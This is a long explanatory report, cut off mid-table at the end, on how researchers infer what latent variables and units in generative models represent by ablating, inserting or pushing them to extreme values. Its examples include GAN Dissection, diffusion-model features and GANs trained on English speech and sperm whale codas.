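# Intervening on single latent variables as evidence of what generative models represent

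## Generative models, latent variables and interventions

A generative model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that produces new images, sounds or texts resembling the examples in its training data. Many such models start from a short list of numbers and turn it into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The starting numbers and the intermediate numbers that the network computes are its latent variables, or latents, which help determine the output but do not appear in it. Researchers try to find out what a single latent represents by switching it off, turning it up, or pushing it far past any value it took in training, and observing how the output changes. They treat the result as evidence of what the model has learned about faces, speech or whale calls. These experiments resemble those in which neuroscientists damage or stimulate part of a brain,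 and they raise some of the same doubts.

### How the models turn latents into output

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers, z, and computes an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image from either the training set or the generator and estimates the probability that it came from the training set. Training alternates between adjusting D to better separate real images from generated ones and adjusting G so that D makes more mistakes. In theory, given networks of unlimited capacity, the process ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D returns one half for every image. After training, generating a new image requires only one random draw of z and one pass through G.

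This procedure doesn't constrain how the generator uses the individual numbers in z, so one of them might affect hair, lighting and pose at once. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan et al., 2016) addresses this by keeping most of the input as noise and making a small part of it a code. Another network, Q, estimates the code variables from the generated image alone. The generator's training score improves when Q's estimates are accurate, so training pushes the generator to make the code recoverable from the image.

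Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on a standard collection of handwritten digits, using one code variable with ten equally likely categories and two continuous ones drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Their lower bound on the information that the image carries about the ten-way variable soon reached 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, which is the maximum for ten equally likely categories. Without any labels, the model learned to use the ten-way variable mostly for the type of digit, one continuous variable for slant, and the other for width. Matching each category to one digit classified the images with 5% error. A model is disentangled if each latent controls exactly one property and no other latent controls that property. InfoGAN came fairly close to this on this simple data, but its training objective does not guarantee it. The image would carry just as much information about the code if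 each continuous variable changed both slant and width, provided that Q could undo the mixture.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) proposed the other common design, the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network takes a training example and returns a mean and a spread for each latent. The program draws a value for each latent from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and a decoder network reconstructs the example from those values. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distributions differ from a fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because of this penalty, the program can later generate new examples without the encoder by drawing latents from the prior and running the decoder.

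A normal distribution has no bounds, so "outside the training range" is a matter of degree in a VAE. In a standard normal distribution, about one draw in 370 falls below −3 or above 3. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) varied each of ten continuous latents of a digit-drawing VAE from −3 to 3 while holding the digit at 8. One latent seemed to rotate the 8 and another to change its size. The other eight had no visible effect.

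### Input latents and hidden units

The latents described so far are input latents, which the program samples at the start. The network then computes the values of its hidden units from them, layer by layer. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) write a generator as two functions in sequence, r = h(z) and x = f(r), where z is the input, r is the output of one chosen layer and x is the image. One layer in one of their generators has 512 units, each a small map of values covering the image.

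The program draws the input latents independently of one another, but it computes all the hidden units from the same z. Two hidden units can therefore be statistically dependent through a common cause even where neither influences the other, as Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*.

Researchers who work on large language and image models often study sparse autoencoder features. They train a second network to rewrite a layer's hidden values as a sum of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because a feature's value is computed from the hidden units, it shares causes with neighbouring features, just as hidden units share causes with one another.

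### Interventions and average effects

Intervening on a latent variable z, written do(z = v), means setting it to a chosen value v regardless of what would normally determine it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define this precisely by treating the network as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of other variables and random noise. The intervention replaces the function for z with the constant v and leaves every other function unchanged. In a diagram of the network, this removes the arrows into z but keeps the arrows out of it.

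The usual summary of the result is the average treatment effect, or ATE, a term from medical and social statistics. It is the mean change in some measured property Y of the output when the latent moves from a baseline value to another value:

ATE = E[Y | do(z = 1)] − E[Y | do(z = 0)]

where E stands for the mean over all the randomness that remains. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model generates sequences of clicks and that a researcher draws four sets of noise and runs each of them twice.

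| Noise draw | Clicks with z = 0 | Clicks with z = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| D | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

The ATE is 1.5 clicks. A medical trial could never fill in both middle columns for the same patient, who either takes the drug or does not, but a generator can repeat a run with identical noise. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) use this property in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*. They trained a GAN with code variables on the sounds of sperm whales, drew 2,500 sets of noise, and ran each set at every tested value of a code variable.

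The ATE is always relative to a baseline, and a latent often has no natural one. Zero milligrams of a drug means no drug, but zero may be an ordinary middle value of a latent. Beguš and colleagues report effects against −1 and against +1, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract the average result over an interval of settings. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the ATE. If a latent added two clicks under half the noise draws and removed two under the other half, its ATE would be zero although it changed every output. To avoid this, Besserve and colleagues average the absolute size of each change, but this loses the direction.

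### Where an experiment adds something to a correlation

An easier way to study a latent is to generate many outputs normally, record the latents, and look only at the outputs for which z happened to equal v. This is conditioning, which statisticians often warn against confusing with intervention. For example, people who carry umbrellas get rained on more often, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain.

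For an input latent the warning does not apply. Write n for all the other inputs. The two distributions of outputs are

P(x | z = v) = Σₙ P(x | z = v, n) · P(n | z = v)

P(x | do(z = v)) = Σₙ P(x | z = v, n) · P(n)

with an integral in place of the sum if n is continuous. The first factor is the same in both lines, since the generator performs the same arithmetic on v and n however v came about. The lines differ only in how they weight the noise. But the program draws z independently of n, so learning that z equals v carries no information about n, and P(n | z = v) = P(n). Hence

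P(x | z = v) = P(x | do(z = v)).

Nothing upstream causes the input latent z, so z and the rest of the input cannot share a common cause. Within the training range, intervening on z therefore reveals nothing about the average output that enough ordinary samples would not. Intervening does require far fewer samples, and paired runs show how the effect varies from one noise draw to the next.

The equality needs two conditions, and both are hard to meet in practice. The first is that the value v occurs in training. If it doesn't, the left-hand side is undefined but the right-hand side can still be computed, so an extreme setting produces something that no correlation could, and there is no ordinary output to check it against. The range of training values can also be less clear than it looks. Beguš and colleagues take it to be −1 to 1 for their network, which is right for the noise, but their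 code variables took only the values 0 and 1. For a code variable, the equality strictly covers only those two values, so even 0.5 or −1 is new. They defend treating the variable as continuous by citing earlier work, which found that the effects already appear between −1 and 1.

The latents also have to come from the random draw. In a VAE, a researcher may instead feed real photographs to the encoder and study the latents it returns. They depend on the photograph, so they may correlate with anything that tends to occur in such photographs. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) warns that a latent can correlate with a property in this way and still have no effect on it when the decoder generates new samples.

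For hidden units, the difference by conditioning and the ATE can differ even in ordinary generation. Suppose a toy network has one input, z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two hidden units copy it, so h₁ = z and h₂ = z, and the output contains a tree exactly when h₂ = 1. In ordinary samples there is a tree whenever h₁ is 1 and never when it is 0, so the difference by conditioning is 1. If we set h₁ by hand, h₂ still follows z and trees appear half the time whichever value h₁ has, so the ATE is 0. Bau and colleagues faced this problem in real image generators, where a unit that is active wherever trees appear might not cause any tree, and they used interventions to find out whether it did.

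The opposite error is also possible. Let the output be the number y = h₁ − h₂, with both units copying z as before. In ordinary operation y is always 0, so sampling would never show a connection with h₁. Yet the average of y is 0.5 under do(h₁ = 1) and −0.5 under do(h₁ = 0), which gives an ATE of 1.

Experiments on hidden units are therefore the informative ones, but they can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. In both toy networks, half of the runs under intervention combine h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0 or the reverse, which never happens without intervention. The states that a model reaches without intervention, with their frequencies, make up its natural distribution; all others are off-distribution. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if every resulting output is one that the untouched model could have produced. They show that setting a group of units to values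 it takes in normal operation is faithful if the group shares no input latents with the other units. Setting an input latent to a value from its training range is trivially faithful, but most hidden units have no such guarantee.

### The experimental designs

Ablation removes a latent's contribution by fixing it at a baseline, such as zero or its mean. It resembles a lesion study, in which a neurologist infers a brain region's function from the abilities a patient loses when that region is damaged.

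A double dissociation needs two interventions, one that impairs function A but spares B and one that impairs B but spares A. The textbook case in neurology is a pair of patients, one who speaks haltingly but understands well and one who speaks fluently but understands little.

Stimulation means setting a latent, or a set of neurons, to a high value to see what appears. Surgeons do the same when they pass a weak current into the exposed cortex of an awake patient and watch for a twitch or ask what the patient feels.

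An extreme-value intervention sets a latent well outside its training range. Chen and colleagues trained with values from −1 to 1 and then went modestly beyond that range, to −2 and 2. Beguš and colleagues went up to 12.5. The closest brain experiment is to stimulate neurons with a current strong enough to make them fire faster than they ever do naturally.

### Encoding, representing and three views

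Papers in this field use "encode" and "represent" almost interchangeably, and a good part of the disagreement comes from the difference between them. In this report, a latent encodes a property if the property varies systematically with the latent's value. It represents the property if the model also uses it as an encoding of that property in normal operation. In the first toy network, h₁ encodes the presence of a tree because the two always occur together, but it does not represent the tree's presence because nothing later in the network uses h₁. Both philosophers and engineers dispute what counts as using a latent in this way.

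One view holds that a latent encodes whatever property changes consistently when a researcher changes the latent, so a careful intervention is good evidence of what the model has learned. Another holds that such an intervention shows only how a latent can affect the output, and that a claim about representation needs separate evidence of how the model uses the latent without intervention. A third holds that a single latent is the wrong thing to test, because a model may store a property in a subspace, a set of directions that may each mix many latents.

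## The view that a latent's effect shows what it encodes

A hidden unit that is active wherever a tree appears in the picture may help produce the tree. It may instead share a cause with the units that do, as h₁ did in the toy network, or produce something that usually accompanies trees, such as the sky behind them. Forcing the unit to zero can distinguish these possibilities. If the tree vanishes and the church beside it stays, the unit was helping to produce the tree.

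People who hold that a latent encodes whatever it changes base their view on this argument. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write that correlations between units and objects suggest, but do not prove, that the units make the generator draw the objects. They add that in a network that classifies photographs, the picture comes first and a unit may respond to a lamp shade in it, whereas a generator's unit takes its value before the picture exists and so cannot be detecting anything in it. The generator's unit could still be a dead end like h₁.

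Work on classifiers also supports the complaint about correlations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, identified the pattern of activity that correlated best with each image class in a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. In the deeper half of the network, removing a class's pattern harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of that class. The test used only ten images per class, but correlation would have been a misleading guide to what those patterns do.

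### GAN Dissection, step by step

The classic application of the argument is GAN Dissection, a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of Progressive GANs, then a leading type of image generator. Each network had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. A layer must contain information about any trees in the picture, since the rest of the network computes the whole picture from that layer. The researchers therefore asked whether a small set of the layer's units carries this information, so that the trees depend mainly on those units and hardly at all on the others.

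The researchers began by matching units to objects. A segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel by object, marked the trees in every generated picture. The researchers enlarged each unit's map to the size of the picture and kept the region where its value exceeded a threshold. They calculated the overlap by dividing the area shared by this region and the trees by the total area the two covered. If the unit's region covers 40 pixels, the trees cover 50 and the two share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit reached an overlap of 0.34 with tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

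Such labels are easily overturned. Human raters who saw only the 20 pictures that most activated one unit called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 pictures the unit matched ceilings more often than sofas.

The researchers then intervened. They ablated a set of units by forcing them to zero, and inserted the set by forcing each unit to a constant, k. The constant differs from one class of object to another but not from picture to picture. For doors, it is the units' average value at places where the generator ordinarily draws a door. Their version of the ATE compares the two forced states:

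δ = ( E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)] ) / E[s(x)]

Here s is the share of the picture that the segmentation model labels as the object, x_on is the picture with the units inserted, x_off is the picture with them ablated, and x is the untouched picture. Dividing by the object's usual share makes rare objects comparable with common ones.

The formula adds the effects of ablation and insertion, so δ can be high even when ablation has no effect. Suppose that trees ordinarily fill 20% of a picture. If ablating one set of units reduces this to 10% and inserting them raises it to 50%, then δ = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 2. If ablating another set leaves it at 20% and inserting them raises it to 60%, δ is again 2, although the trees did not depend on those units. The ablation result therefore needs to be checked separately.

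It remained to choose the set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues gave each unit u a weight αᵤ between 0 and 1 that determines how far the intervention goes. With a weight of 0.25, ablation removes a quarter of the unit's value and insertion moves the value a quarter of the way to k. They started from weights proportional to the overlaps and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise

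−δ + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the length of the list of weights and λ sets how heavily the procedure penalises it. The penalty favours small sets. At the end they kept the 20 units with the largest weights and used the same 20 in every picture.

### What 20 units could remove

In 1,000 pictures of conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units the researchers chose. Tables and chairs were harder to remove. They became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced them.

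Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Chairs are almost essential to a conference room, for example, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that more than 20 units contribute to chairs. The 2020 work gives some support to the simpler explanation. In a generator of kitchens, a threshold on one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet the generator often produced large windows while that unit was inactive. Bau and colleagues conclude that other units may also be able to produce windows.

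Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 church images. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the new picture showed the wall and its windows. Holders of the view regard this as some of their best evidence, because removing units that merely controlled a patch of green pixels should have left a hole or a smear. The researchers infer that the generator computes parts of the building that are hidden in the finished picture.

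Another experiment in the 2018 paper has the cleanest control. The researchers picked by eye 20 units that were most active where pictures had visible flaws, and ablated them. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random ablation. Ablation alone evidently doesn't improve a picture, so the gain must come from what those particular units do.

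### Where doors appeared

The effect of insertion depended on location. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their constant at a single point of the layer's map. On a church wall, a door appeared with a size, material and orientation that suited the building. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window or bricks. In the sky or on a tree, the same 20 values produced no door. The researchers traced the change through the later layers and found that it grew until the twelfth, and that it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees and sky. They describe the later layers as vetoing the door, but say they do not know how this happens. The 2020 experiment repeated the test at every location in 10,000 pictures, with the same pattern of results.

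Fixed values for twenty units cannot specify a wooden door in one picture and a stone archway in another, so the look of the door must come from the rest of the network. Holders of the view take this as support because it suggests that the units encode something as abstract as "door" rather than a pattern of pixels. But what the units encode must then include a condition, roughly "a door here, if the surroundings permit one", and whether the surroundings permit one depends on the other units and on the later layers. The units do not produce a door in the sky, so someone who had tested them only there would have concluded that they encode nothing.

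An average over locations also describes the effect badly. Suppose an insertion produces a door at one location in twenty and nothing at the rest. The average effect is 0.05 doors, although no location has an effect of that size.

The units may also not encode doors specifically. Since they work best on top of an existing window, they might encode an opening in a wall, with later layers turning a large opening into a door. The segmentation model would detect a new door either way. Inserting the same units at different heights on a wall could help to decide, because if they encode an opening, one placed halfway up should become a window.

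### Single features in current image generators

Most image generators are now diffusion models rather than the GANs that GAN Dissection studied. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in one or more steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Researchers have run similar tests on them, mostly using the sparse autoencoder features described earlier instead of hidden units.

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, including Bau, did this for the fast text-to-image model SDXL Turbo. They turn a feature on or off by adding or subtracting its direction in a chosen region of the picture. In their benchmark, they run the model from the same noise on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and move features from one run into the other. They measure how much closer the picture comes to the other prompt and how much it changes overall.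 They tested nine kinds of edit, with between 20 and 47 prompt pairs for each, and features did better than single neurons in eight. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture. Apparently the features in the region helped determine where the object stood, but the prompt was still enough to produce it somewhere. Because the benchmark moves sets of features of various sizes, it is weaker evidence about any single feature.

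In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) report a result similar to the one with doors. They added single features to FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters. The effect usually resembled the pictures in which the feature was most active, but only when the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". Subtracting a feature sometimes worked but removed only small details. The paper shows examples and does not report how often steering succeeded.

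*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, published in January 2026, ablated attention heads, the components that carry information from the prompt into the picture in this kind of model. Blocking one head's access to the words for spatial relations reduced the accuracy of the objects' arrangement from 67% to 33%. Blocking another's access to the word for the object reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads made almost no difference. A head computes many numbers, so ablating one locates a function less precisely than intervening on a single latent would.

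In *D-Scope*, the largest and most recent test of single features, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress ten artistic styles in two diffusion models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, by changing one feature for each style. They chose the feature whose share of total activity was highest in that style relative to the other styles. Whenever the feature's value rose above a threshold, they multiplied it by a negative number, which is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. The score is the percentage of the 40 pictures for each style that a classifier no longer assigned to that style.

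| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100.0 | 32.5 |
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Van Gogh | 100.0 | 52.5 |
| Ukiyoe | 75.0 | 2.5 |
| Blossom Season | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Watercolor | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Comic Etch | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Pop Art | 5.0 | 92.5 |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Neon Lines | 2.5 | 90.0 |
| Mean | 53.8 | 44.0 |

When Xu and colleagues applied the feature for a different style, the means were 3.5% and 1.2%. These equal the classifier's error rates on untouched pictures, so the mismatched features had no measurable effect on average. The means for the matched features are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested 15 sparse autoencoders for each model and used the same pictures to choose which one to report. Still, the matched feature did better than the mismatched one with all 30 autoencoders.

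The differences between styles are harder to explain on this view. Each feature was the most style-specific one the researchers could find by activity, yet intervening on some erased the style completely, while intervening on others did almost nothing. The results also varied by model: Neon Lines survived in SANA-Sprint but nearly vanished in the other model. What activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does, as holders of the view have always said about correlation. But they cannot conclude that SANA-Sprint has no representation of Neon Lines, since other features may carry the style.

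The same paper also tested whether single features can add a property. In 1,000 cases, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella, the researchers added one feature's direction within the object's outline. The best autoencoders achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a direction computed using a picture of the desired result. Colours and textures were easier to change than an object's state or geometry. The 86% figure should be treated with more caution than those for styles, because the same image-text model chose the feature, scored the result and picked the best of ten strengths for each case, and the comparison included no randomly chosen feature.

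### When holders of the view consider the inference safe

Few of these researchers would claim that any visible change reveals what a latent encodes. The controls they use imply a stricter standard.

Bau and colleagues say that a set of units causes an object if inserting the units makes the object appear and ablating them makes it disappear. By this definition, the result for chairs in conference rooms is at best a partial success, and so are the FLUX.1 features that add a style but cannot remove it.

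The change also has to be specific. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, a paper of May 2026, includes a control for this in a network that solves a puzzle by placing digits on a board. The researchers took 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, and ablated the neurons associated with one of the cells. The probability of that cell's digit fell by 0.59, while the network's score for the other cell's digit hardly changed. Both measurements come from the same run, so general damage to the network cannot explain the difference. Image researchers use random units or mismatched features as a similar check. With one of the autoencoders in *D-Scope*, the matched feature suppressed 89.0% of its style, but the mismatched feature suppressed 49.5%, so the first figure alone would make the effect seem more specific than it was.

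Researchers should choose the units using one set of pictures and measure their effect on another. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 with a scene classifier. They ranked units on the training pictures, then removed the 20 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. On new pictures, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy over all 365 types of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

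The classifier or segmentation model used to measure an intervention's effect must work on the pictures the intervention produces. The segmentation model detected sky and ground in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN. Xu and colleagues had to train new classifiers because the existing one recognised fewer than 10% of styles in pictures their models produced without intervention. Even with the new classifiers, some pictures counted as successes had visible brushwork or traces of mosaic.

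The forced values should be ones that the units take in ordinary operation. The constant k roughly ensures this for each unit on its own, but not for the combination of values. Experiments on models of speech and whale sounds deliberately use extreme values outside the ordinary range.

Finally, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on training to produce disentangled units that people can interpret. They found almost no such units in the first layer of a living-room generator. Only two were at all selective, both for the ceiling. Yet that layer must contain the information about every sofa in the picture, because the generator computes the picture from that layer alone.

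## Extreme values: the method and its results on speech and whale sounds

Bau and colleagues inserted doors using values that the units ordinarily take. Researchers who study generated sound have instead used values far outside the usual range. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, the linguist Gašper Beguš (2020) set input latents to 4.5, 15 and 25 in a network trained only with values from −1 to 1. He argues that such values can reveal each latent's underlying function.

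### Seven latents for one sound

The network was a WaveGAN, a GAN that turns 100 latents into one second of raw audio. It learned from 5,463 word beginnings cut from recordings of American English. Each contained a p, t or k followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and 533 also had an s before the consonant, as in "spit". English speakers release a puff of air after the p in "pit" but not in "spit", and Beguš tested whether the network would learn this rule from unlabelled sound. It learned the rule imperfectly. The puff was shorter on average after an s, but in about one in eight generated syllables with an s, it was longer than in any training syllable with an s.

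To find the latents responsible for the s, Beguš generated 3,800 sounds from random inputs and marked by hand the ones that contained it. There were 271, or 7.13%. He then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of an s from the latents:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₀₀z₁₀₀

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and each coefficient b is the change in these log-odds when its latent rises by one unit. Beguš fitted six versions, some allowing curved relationships, and all gave similar results. Seven latents were much more strongly associated with the odds than the other 93.

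Because these input latents are drawn independently, the regression already estimates causal effects within the training range. But it had fewer than three examples of an s per latent, so Beguš tested the ranking by intervening. When he set each of the seven latents to the end of the training range that favoured an s, 73 of 100 sounds contained an s or something like it. A single latent could match this only far outside the range. With the latent z₁₁ at −15, 87 of 100 sounds contained an s, and at −25, 96 did.

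Even a modest effect can produce these percentages. Suppose the log-odds of an s are −2.5 when a latent is 0 and rise by 0.5 with each unit. The probability of an s is then 8% at 0, 12% at 1 and 99% at 15. If the relationship continues outside the training range, almost any latent with a real effect inside the range will seem to determine the outcome almost completely at a large enough value. The rate at 15 or 25 is therefore a poor measure of how much a latent matters in ordinary generation.

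Beguš also set 31 latents to 4.5 or −4.5, one at a time, and generated 100 sounds for each. Latents with larger regression coefficients generally produced more sounds with an s, while several with small coefficients left the rate near 7%. Two latents, z₄₁ and z₉₈, had small coefficients because the hiss died away within the training range, but they produced many s sounds at the extreme value. Beguš left them out of further analysis because he thought the network had probably not encoded the s in them during training, and that the s at extreme values might be a by-product of something else. The method therefore needs its regression step, since an extreme value alone can produce a clear effect that is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

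He then moved each of the seven latents from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.5, holding the remaining 99 fixed. For six of them, the hiss grew significantly quieter relative to the vowel until it vanished. With z₁₁, as the hiss faded, a p, t or k with its puff of air began to replace it, so the rest of the syllable changed to fit, much as the inserted doors suited their buildings.

Beguš suggests that the seven latents jointly control whether the s is present and that each also shapes the hiss differently. At extreme values, measures of how the hiss's energy was spread across high and low frequencies differed between some of the latents. At the last value before the s disappeared, these measures generally did not differ, so the evidence for separate roles comes only from the extreme values. Beguš calls the cut-off at seven somewhat arbitrary and thinks other latents probably contribute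 too.

### Codes for words and for repeated syllables

A plain WaveGAN has only noise latents. Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, added code variables and the network Q from InfoGAN. In ciwGAN, exactly one code variable is 1 and the rest are 0, so a code for four words needs four variables. In fiwGAN, each code variable is a bit that can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so two bits are enough for four words and n bits for 2ⁿ. Since several words share a bit, the bit can stand for something smaller than a word. A fiwGAN trained on words including "suit" and "dark" occasionally generated "start", although neither that word nor the sequence st appeared in its training data.

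Beguš (2020), in *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested ciwGAN on a more abstract pattern called reduplication. Many languages change a word's meaning by repeating its first syllable, so that "pala" becomes "papala". This is hard to learn because the speaker has to copy whatever syllable the word begins with rather than attach a fixed one. Beguš trained the network on 996 unlabeled recordings of one speaker saying bare and reduplicated words. The code had two variables, so in training it was always [1, 0] or [0, 1].

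With the code at [1, 0], 22 of 100 sounds were reduplicated, compared with 60 at [0, 1]. When Beguš replaced the 1 with a 5, the counts became 2 and 87. The extreme value enlarged a difference that was already clear within the training range, which is the best case for the method.

Changing the code still did not reliably turn a bare word into a reduplicated one. Beguš moved the code gradually from [1.5, 0] to [0, 1.5] with 100 different sets of noise. In 55 of them, the word stayed bare or stayed reduplicated throughout. In the other 45, it changed from bare to reduplicated. The repeated syllable was the only major difference in about 25 of these, and in the rest other sounds changed as well.

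The training data also contained 132 recordings of words beginning with s, which the speaker never reduplicated. Beguš used a regression to find a noise latent that controlled the s. When he set this latent to 7 and the code to [0, 7.25], about 33 of 100 sounds were reduplicated words with an s, such as "sa-siru". If the network had only learned to attach familiar syllables, it should have produced words like "ta-siru", but Beguš found none in which the two consonants clearly differed. A WaveGAN without Q, trained on the same recordings, produced at most 4 reduplicated words with an s in 100. These results are good evidence that the network learned to copy, although Beguš judged all the sounds himself and had to use values far outside the training range to get reduplication and an s in the same word.

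### The whale network

In speech, a linguist can check whether a latent's effect corresponds to a sound or rule that people use. Beguš and colleagues apply the method, which they call causal disentanglement with extreme values, to sperm whale sounds, where no such check exists. Their study was published in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026.

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are series of clicks lasting less than two seconds. Biologists have traditionally classified codas by the number of clicks and their relative timing. The type 1+1+3, for example, has two widely spaced clicks followed by three close together. The recordings include about 22 types, but many are rare. The researchers therefore trained a fiwGAN on 2,209 codas of the five most common types, none of which has more than five clicks.

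The network takes five code bits and 95 noise latents. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to change, is

V(D, G, Q) = V_WGAN(D, G) − λ · L_I(G, Q)

Training adjusts the discriminator D to increase this loss, and the generator G and the network Q to decrease it. The first term is the ordinary WaveGAN loss, in which D estimates how far generated sounds are from real ones. L_I, which is weighted by λ, is a lower bound on the information the sound carries about the code. G can therefore reduce the loss by generating more realistic codas or by making the code easier to recover from them.

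Beguš and colleagues chose five bits, which allow 32 codes, many more than the five coda types, so that bits could stand for properties that combine. They argue that with so few bits, a property that closely matches one of them must be very important for generating convincing codas. The loss supports a weaker conclusion, because L_I favours whatever Q can recover easily, and a conspicuous property might be easy to recover without adding much to realism.

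They also use the loss to justify extreme values. Because L_I ties the code to the sound only loosely, the relationship between the two often becomes apparent only outside the training range. There, they say, each bit's primary effect begins to dominate and its secondary effects level off. They call this process disentanglement, so in the whale study the word describes how the output changes as a researcher raises a bit's value, not a property of the trained model.

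### The dose experiment

For each of the 2,500 noise vectors, the researchers raised one bit from −1 to 12.5 in 22 steps while keeping the other four at zero. They repeated this for all five bits, producing more than 250,000 sounds. They describe the procedure as a causal experiment inside the model and explicitly do not claim to show what causes anything in whales.

Keeping the other bits at zero makes the runs easy to compare but limits what they can show. If each bit is 1 half the time in training, the other four are all zero in only one of every sixteen training codes. The experiment would miss an effect that bit 1 has only when bit 2 is also 1, even though the researchers chose the code size to allow combinations.

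The researchers did not use values below −1 because the network too often produced only noise there. The output also became noisier at high values, and they stopped at 12.5 because their measurements remained consistent up to that point. To count clicks, their software ignored peaks that were below a set loudness or too close to another peak. A 2023 preprint by Beguš and colleagues adds that when several sets of peaks met these conditions, the software gave priority to the more evenly spaced set. This is reasonable for counting clicks, but it is a problem for measuring their regularity because noise could make a coda look more even than it is. The published study reports that its conclusions do not depend on particular detector settings.

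Let Yᵢ(t) be the measured property, such as the number of clicks, for noise vector i when the chosen bit has the value t. The ATE relative to a baseline t′ is then the difference between two sample means:

ATE(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(t) − (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(t′), with N = 2,500

The researchers chose −1 as a baseline because the codas there are only just emerging from noise, and +1 because they see disentanglement begin there. To avoid depending on either, they also calculated the incremental causal effect, which is the effect of a very small increase δ in the dose:

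ICE(t) = E[Y(t + δ)] − E[Y(t)]

In practice, they took the change in Y over each step, divided it by the step size of about 0.61, and averaged over the noise vectors. They then averaged over all the steps to get a single number for each bit.

This number depends on a baseline after all. Suppose a sound has 5 clicks at one dose, 7 at the next and 6 at the one after. The changes are +2 and −1, and their average is 0.5, which is just the difference between the last count and the first, divided by the two steps. The middle value cancels out. In the same way, with equal steps from −1 to 12.5,

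average ICE = (1/13.5) · [ mean of Y(12.5) − mean of Y(−1) ]

So the average ICE is the ATE at the highest dose, relative to −1, divided by the length of the range. The two estimates were therefore almost certain to agree, and their agreement adds little to the credibility of the results, although Beguš and colleagues say that the agreement between their methods makes the results more credible.

### Which bit changed what

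The main results are curves of the ATE against the dose. In the training range, the effects of the bits on the number of clicks are heavily mixed. Above that range, the curves level off for four bits but not for bit 1, so Beguš and colleagues conclude that bit 1 primarily encodes the number of clicks. Bit 3 keeps a residual effect, since its curve levels off at a different value from the other three. For the spectral mean, which is the mean frequency of the clicks, the curve that doesn't level off is bit 0's. For spectral regularity, measured by how much the mean frequency varies from click to click within a coda, it is bit 3's.

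The preprint gives the average ICE for each bit over the whole range of doses and for doses of 1 and above. The units differ between properties, so effect sizes can be compared only within a row.

| Average change per unit of the bit | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks, whole range | −0.028 | 0.096 | −0.039 | −0.007 | −0.046 |
| Number of clicks, 1 and above | −0.082 | 0.079 | −0.087 | −0.038 | −0.083 |
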